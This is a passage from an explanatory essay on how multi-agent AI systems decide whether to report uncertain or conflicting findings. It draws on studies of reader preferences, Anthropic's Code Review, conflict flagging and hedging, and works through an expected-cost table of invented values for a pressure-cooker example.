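Readers don't always prefer the more complete report either. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compares two systems that wrote reports for a research competition. On 13 of 17 topics, assessors preferred the system that had covered fewer of the expected points. Its reports were easier to read, but neither readability nor length predicted how strongly assessors preferred it on a given topic. In a second batch, assessors preferred the other system, though chance could explain the reversal. The comparison doesn't show that readers benefit from omissions.

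A code review product has to make the same choice with almost every finding. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes several agents that examine a proposed change at once, each looking for a different kind of problem. Requiring agents to agree would therefore discard most of the bugs they find. A separate step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. The system then merges duplicates and ranks the remaining bugs by severity.

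Developers can also set different standards for different findings. They can limit a review to five minor comments and have it state only how many more there were. For less important folders, they can tell the agents to report a problem only if it is "near-certain and severe". Stating the number is an easy compromise, since readers at least learn that the review left something out.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure covers only the findings engineers saw, so it doesn't show how many real bugs the checking step discarded. One finding that passed the check concerned a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users.

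### What a one-in-four chance is worth

Suppose a lone finding has a one-in-four chance of being true, which is about how often outvoted agents were right in *Minority Sentinel*. Whether to mention it depends on what the user loses if it is true but left out, and on how easily the user can check it.

Let p be the probability that the finding is true. If it is true, omitting it makes the user lose L, so the expected loss is pL. Mentioning it takes the user effort c to read and check, whether or not it is true. If it is false, adopting it makes the user lose W, so the expected loss is (1 − p)W. The table uses invented values for L, c and W, in minutes of the user's time or an equivalent loss, with p = 0.25.

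| Lone finding | L | c | W | Omit | Mention | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooker also comes in red | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| A cheaper seal fits, and a parts list online can confirm it | 40 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| A cheaper seal fits, but only the maker's service desk can confirm it | 40 | 15 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| The maker recalled the cooker because the lid can open | 10,000 | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 5 | 375 |

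All four findings are equally likely to be true, but the lead agent should omit the colour and mention the recall. The seal is worth mentioning if the user can look it up in two minutes, but not if they have to call the service desk to check.

Mentioning a finding is better than omitting it when p is greater than c/L. For the recall, c/L is 5/10,000, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance would justify a mention. For the colour, c/L is 1.5, so even certainty would not justify asking the user to check. A lead agent that drops every finding below a fixed probability, such as 50%, will therefore omit some of the most important warnings.

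The calculation assumes that every user checks the finding and that the check settles the matter. If half of the owners ignored the recall warning, the expected cost of mentioning it would rise to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,252.5, which is more than the expected cost of adopting it, 375. A better answer would tell owners to stop using the cooker until they have compared its model number and date with the notice. That protects them without claiming that the recall applies.

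Mentioning several lone findings also takes up more of the user's time. If there are 20, each with a one in four chance of being true, about 15 will be false, and a user who spends five minutes on each finding will need 100 minutes. The lead agent can avoid much of this by having a subagent check the serious ones, then adopting or omitting them based on the results.

Final answers seldom mention conflicts. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted conflicting figures in sets of documents. The final reports flagged only 13% to 24% of the conflicts, depending on how the agents divided the work. A lead agent can flag a conflict only if both figures reach it.

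Telling models to be cautious may make little difference. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in these reports had some passages supporting them and others contradicting them, and telling the models to hedge and point out conflicts barely changed that share. The measure may be too strict, because it can count a sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" as two one-sided claims.

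Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions from search results, compared each answer with the sources, then listed any conflicts for the models and asked them to try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of the 50 wrong answers that had conflicts and changed only 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models corrected between 37% and 64% of their wrong answers and changed less than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of the improvement may have come just from having a second try.

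One of the answers that changed from correct to incorrect was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first chose the correct answer, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After seeing the list of conflicts, it switched because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing itself as illegal.
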